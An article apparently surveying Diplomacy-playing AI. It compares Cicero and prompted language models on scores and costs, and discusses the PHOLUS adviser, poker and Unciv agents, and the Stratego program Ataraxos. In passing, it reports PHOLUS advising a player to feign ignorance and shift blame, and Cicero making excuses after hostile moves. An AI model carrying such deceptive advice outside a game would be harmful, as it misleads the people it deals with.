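Nobody appears to have published games in which language models released in 2026 play full-press Diplomacy against people or Cicero. The 2026 studies of Diplomacy play put such models against copies of themselves or use a single model as a training opponent. In earlier studies, Richelieu narrowly beat a version of Cicero with unpublished settings, but in games without human players, and DipLLM beat Cicero in no-press games, which have no negotiation. Neither result can show how a prompted model would do in the kind of league that Cicero entered.

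The benchmark's Game Scores predate a year of rapid improvement in general models. A much stronger model might win nearly every game against six copies of Devstral-Small, and the score could then measure only how quickly it won. Using stronger opponents would be more informative than testing more models.

### Why the scores don't share a scale

The three sets of full-press results come from different games, so Cicero's 25.8% and o3's 41.2 don't show which is the better player.

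| | Cicero's league | Cicero and people, 2024 | Benchmark for prompted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents | Six people unaware of the program | People who expected a program, and copies of Cicero | Six copies of Devstral-Small |
| Power | Varied | Varied | France only |
| Negotiation per turn | Five minutes | Ten minutes | Three rounds of messages |
| End of the game | 1908 | After about fourteen movement turns | 1925 |
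| Main measure | Sum-of-squares score | Wins and supply centres | Game Score |

No formula can convert a Game Score into a sum-of-squares score or the reverse, because a Game Score counts only the model's own centres, while a sum-of-squares score also depends on how the other players divided theirs. For example, if France survives to the end with five centres, its Game Score is 30 whatever the others have. Its sum-of-squares score is 10.5% if the others have 10, 8, 6, 3, 2 and 0 centres, but 15.1% if five of them have five centres and the sixth has four.

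The two scores also weight results differently. Going from 17 to 18 centres in the last year adds one point to a Game Score, from 42 to 43, but can add nearly 30 percentage points to a sum-of-squares score.

Researchers could fairly easily solve the scoring problem by saving the final position of every benchmark game and calculating both scores from it. The difference in opponents would remain, and it matters more. A score of 25.8% against people would mean something very different from the same score against six copies of a small model that often holds its units.

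Cicero and prompted models would be easier to compare if they played the same opponent. Meta has released Cicero's code, so researchers could have Cicero play France against the same six copies of Devstral-Small, with the same game-year limit of 1925, and compare its Game Score with o3's. They would have to adapt Cicero to rounds of messages instead of a clock, and it might predict language models' moves less well than people's. Testing a prompted model against people would better address the question of human-level play, but would cost more. The model would take Cicero's place in a blitz league, or a few seats at a table of paid volunteers, as in the 2024 games. Its harness would also have to fit the reading, writing and planning into five or ten minutes a turn.

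## What specialised agents cost and what they are still used for

Testing Cicero and a prompted model against the same opponents would be cheap compared with building Cicero. The supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* lists much of the hardware used, and Duffy and colleagues give prices for their harness.

| | Cicero | Prompted model |
|---|---|---|
| Training on Diplomacy | Dialogue model: 100,000 steps on 256 V100 processors. Order-predicting model: 250,000 steps on 128. Self-play: hardware unpublished | None |
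| Human games | 125,261 | None |
| Expert labour | Marking nonsense in over 3,200 messages, plus smaller tasks | Writing and testing prompts |
| Playing | Seven machines with eight V100s each, in blitz games | About $1 a game for a model with 24 billion parameters |
| Measuring strength | 40 league games against people | $15 to $250 for 20 games against a small model |

### Reading the bills

A V100 is an Nvidia graphics processor, and a step is one update of a model's weights after it processes a batch of examples. Meta trained two more networks, the anchor policy and the imitation intent model, with the same set-up as the order-predicting model. The supplement gives the number of steps rather than hours, so the cost can only be guessed. If every step took a second and a processor cost a dollar an hour, those four runs would take about 34,000 processor-hours and cost about $34,000.

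That leaves out the self-play run, the 16 classifiers that filter nonsense and every failed experiment. The salaries of the paper's 26 named authors very likely cost more than the processors.

Cicero is also expensive to run at speed. In the blitz league, playing one seat took six machines for the conversations and a seventh for the orders. At the same assumed price, a two-hour game would cost about $110. Even with seven machines, Cicero needed 10 to 30 seconds to write a message. Meta ran fewer test games against six copies of Cicero because of the computing cost.

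At 2025 cloud prices, the $15 in the table is for Mistral-Small, or 75 cents a game, and the $250 is for o3, or $12.50 a game. But o3 played only one of the seven powers. A game with o3 playing all seven would cost roughly $80 to $90, whether or not the published figures include the cost of the six small models it played against.

### What each budget buys

Meta's investment produced an agent that plays one game at a known level. Cicero scored 25.8% against people in fast games, and no prompted model has a comparable result. But very little of that investment would carry over to another negotiation game. Repeating the method would require tens of thousands of recorded games with their messages, which few games have. Even for Diplomacy, Meta has ruled out releasing the webDiplomacy messages, so other researchers can run Cicero but can't retrain its dialogue model on the same data.

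A prompted model can play almost any game that can be described in text, but nobody knows in advance how well it will play. Each game needs a new harness, and Duffy and colleagues spent months on the prompts for theirs. Once the harness exists, switching to a newer model takes little work.

Testing a program against people also costs money. In the study of advice described below, each player received a $70 gift card per game and up to $29 more for good results. Paying the 41 players therefore cost at least $2,870, more than the cost of eleven benchmark runs with o3.

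### Advice for beginners

Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, turned Cicero from a player into an adviser. Their system, PHOLUS, follows a person's game and shows the moves and messages Cicero would choose if it were playing the same power. It updates its advice whenever the person sends a message.

The researchers ran twelve games, each with two to five people and copies of Cicero in the other seats. Turns lasted ten minutes and games about three hours. The veterans came from Diplomacy websites and tournaments. The novices came mainly from university board game clubs and had never played Diplomacy or learned its rules.

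On each turn, the researchers randomly assigned every player to one of four settings: no advice, advice on messages, advice on moves, or both. This let them compare the same person with and without advice. However, a novice who learns from the advice in spring may still benefit in fall, even if PHOLUS shows none then, so the measured effect may be smaller than the true one.

| Players | Move advice accepted | Message advice accepted |
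|---|---|---|
| Novices | 32.6% of 872 | 6.3% of 1,413 |
| Veterans | 6.4% of 2,807 | 3.4% of 2,912 |

Gu and colleagues measured whether the advice helped by using a regression to predict how many supply centres a player gains or loses in a turn. The regression accounts for the player's power, experience and advice setting, and for how far the game has progressed. Having no advice had a coefficient of about −0.05 centres per turn, which would add up to 0.7 of a centre over fourteen turns. Move advice was associated with slightly better results, both kinds together with the best results, and message advice alone with worse results.

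Effects this small could be partly chance with only 41 players. But the pattern fits what Wongkamjan and colleagues found when people played against Cicero: it was better at tactics than at persuasion.

Gu and colleagues also conclude, on weaker evidence, that PHOLUS's advice brings novices up to the level of veterans. In five games, novices received both kinds of advice. Only one player was eliminated, and in the other four games the novices finished with more centres than they started with. But twelve centres have no owner at the start, so an average player can go from 3.1 centres to as many as 4.9 just by taking a share of them.

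The novices often seem to have had small positions. The paper reports 333 suggested moves for novices in 134 sets, or about 2.5 per set. A set has one order for each unit, so these novices averaged fewer than the three units most powers start with, unless many of the sets came from retreats and builds.

At the start of a turn, 80% of novices' own orders already matched the suggested moves, which left the advice little to change. By the end of the turn, agreement had fallen by 10%. Gu and colleagues read this as a sign that novices didn't follow the advice blindly.

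The acceptance rates understate how much players used the message advice, because players often rewrote it. For example, when PHOLUS suggested "bounce in Galicia again?" (a deliberate standoff there), the player sent the same question as a full sentence.

Sometimes the player had a better idea than PHOLUS. In one game, Italy had captured Warsaw from Russia, and Russia asked about the attack. PHOLUS suggested feigning ignorance and shifting the blame, much as Cicero made excuses after its own hostile moves. Italy's player ignored this, asked Turkey to support the army in Warsaw, and kept the city.

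PHOLUS works out what would be best for Cicero in the player's position, which may not suit the player's plans. It sometimes recommended attacking a power that the player wanted as an ally. In a survey after the games, participants said the move advice was helpful but short-sighted in complicated positions, where it did not account for how allies would work together.

### A standing opponent

Researchers also use Cicero to fill seats when they have too few human players. It won eight of the twelve games in Gu and colleagues' study. Richelieu and DipLLM both used Cicero as a baseline, and the deception detector CTRL-D uses Cicero's value function without the rest of the agent.

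A program with published code makes a useful opponent because it doesn't change between studies, whereas companies regularly update or withdraw their general models. But Cicero's strength depends on its settings, and the versions used in the Richelieu and DipLLM studies may have differed a good deal in strength. People also get used to Cicero, and Wongkamjan and colleagues found that returning players were better at recognising it than first-time players.

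### Language models that call an engine

PHOLUS passes an engine's advice to a person, and researchers have given language models the same kind of help in other games. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) introduces ToolPoker, a language model that can consult poker solvers, programs that compute strategies that are very hard to exploit. The researchers put several solvers and calculators behind a single interface, so the model needs only one call. They first trained the model on examples of when and how to make the call, then used reinforcement learning to improve how it used the answers.

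*Digital Player* (2025) describes CivAgent, which negotiates in Unciv, a strategy game in the style of Civilization. CivAgent can compare the results of different choices by calling a simulator that plays about ten rounds in a second. Hand-written rules move the units, leaving diplomacy to the language model. *Digital Player* suggests that a program trained by reinforcement learning could later replace the simulator.

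Nobody appears to have published a system in which a language model calls a Diplomacy engine while it plays. Such a system might have stopped Kimi-K2 from giving up Constantinople.

The language model would still have to judge how much a broken promise will harm its position later, because the engine would not account for this. CivAgent's simulator assumes that diplomatic relations stay constant, and Cicero's value function has a similar limit.

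### The case that specialised agents are obsolete

Duffy and colleagues point out that all earlier Diplomacy programs needed some training for the game, while models in their harness do not. A specialised program also stops improving when its developers stop training it, whereas a harness gets a better player whenever a company releases a better model, and its users don't pay for that training directly.

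Guan and colleagues object instead that Cicero depends heavily on human games and needs a separate planner, whereas Richelieu uses one language model to both negotiate and plan.

*PokerSkill* (2026) makes a similar claim about poker, which specialised programs have long dominated. It gives a language model detailed, rule-based advice and reports competitive play in heads-up (two-player) no-limit hold'em without training or a solver. The researchers say the rules alone don't make a strong strategy and the model supplies the judgement about context. As with the Diplomacy harness, some of the skill comes from the people who wrote the instructions.

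The evidence from poker is mixed. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, from three months earlier, found that language models had trouble choosing the moves a solver would, and it introduced ToolPoker to address this.

### The case for specialised training

No prompted model has beaten Cicero in a well-matched test. Richelieu's narrow lead came against a version of Cicero with unknown settings, and DipLLM was trained on Diplomacy rather than only prompted.

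Specialised training is also still setting records in other games. Stratego is a two-player war game in which each side secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10³³ possible ways. A piece's identity stays hidden until it fights. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) presents Ataraxos, which played 20 games against the four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer, winning 15, losing one and drawing four.

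Niemeijer had some advantages. The match lasted three weeks, so he had time to look for weaknesses between games, and he knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him. Ataraxos later won 38 of 40 games against people attending the 2025 world championship. According to Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego* (2026), *Nature* published the research in its issue of 1 October 2026.

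Ataraxos learned entirely by playing against itself. One network arranges the pieces, another chooses moves, and a third estimates what each hidden piece is. Before each move, Ataraxos samples plausible arrangements of the opponent's pieces and plays out its options up to 40 moves ahead, which takes about 1.3 seconds on average.

Ataraxos's training also includes a penalty like Cicero's, but this one pulls the agent towards random moves instead of human play. This keeps Ataraxos from becoming predictable too early, and the researchers gradually weaken the penalty.

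The training took 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors for a week and four more for four days, or about 3,100 processor-hours. Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026) reports the cost as under $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash, the Stratego program that Google DeepMind presented in 2022. The price of training a specialised agent can therefore fall steeply too. For $8,000, one could benchmark o3 in Diplomacy 32 times.

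Ataraxos is weaker evidence about Diplomacy. It played these matches against people, so the matches don't show how a prompted model would do at Stratego. Stratego players also have no partners, so Ataraxos couldn't have the trouble that DORA had in Diplomacy after learning without human data.

Sokota and colleagues also set records with the same techniques in the cooperative game Hanabi and in *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third. But in the *dou dizhu* tests, one program played both partners, so the tests did not measure cooperation with an unfamiliar partner. None of these games involves negotiation in free text.

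Their claim covers only problems where one can build a fast, accurate simulator. Software can easily simulate Diplomacy's rules, but not what six people will write to one another. A cheap new Diplomacy engine therefore looks most feasible for tactics, using human games to keep its play familiar to people. A general language model could then negotiate and call the engine for advice on moves.
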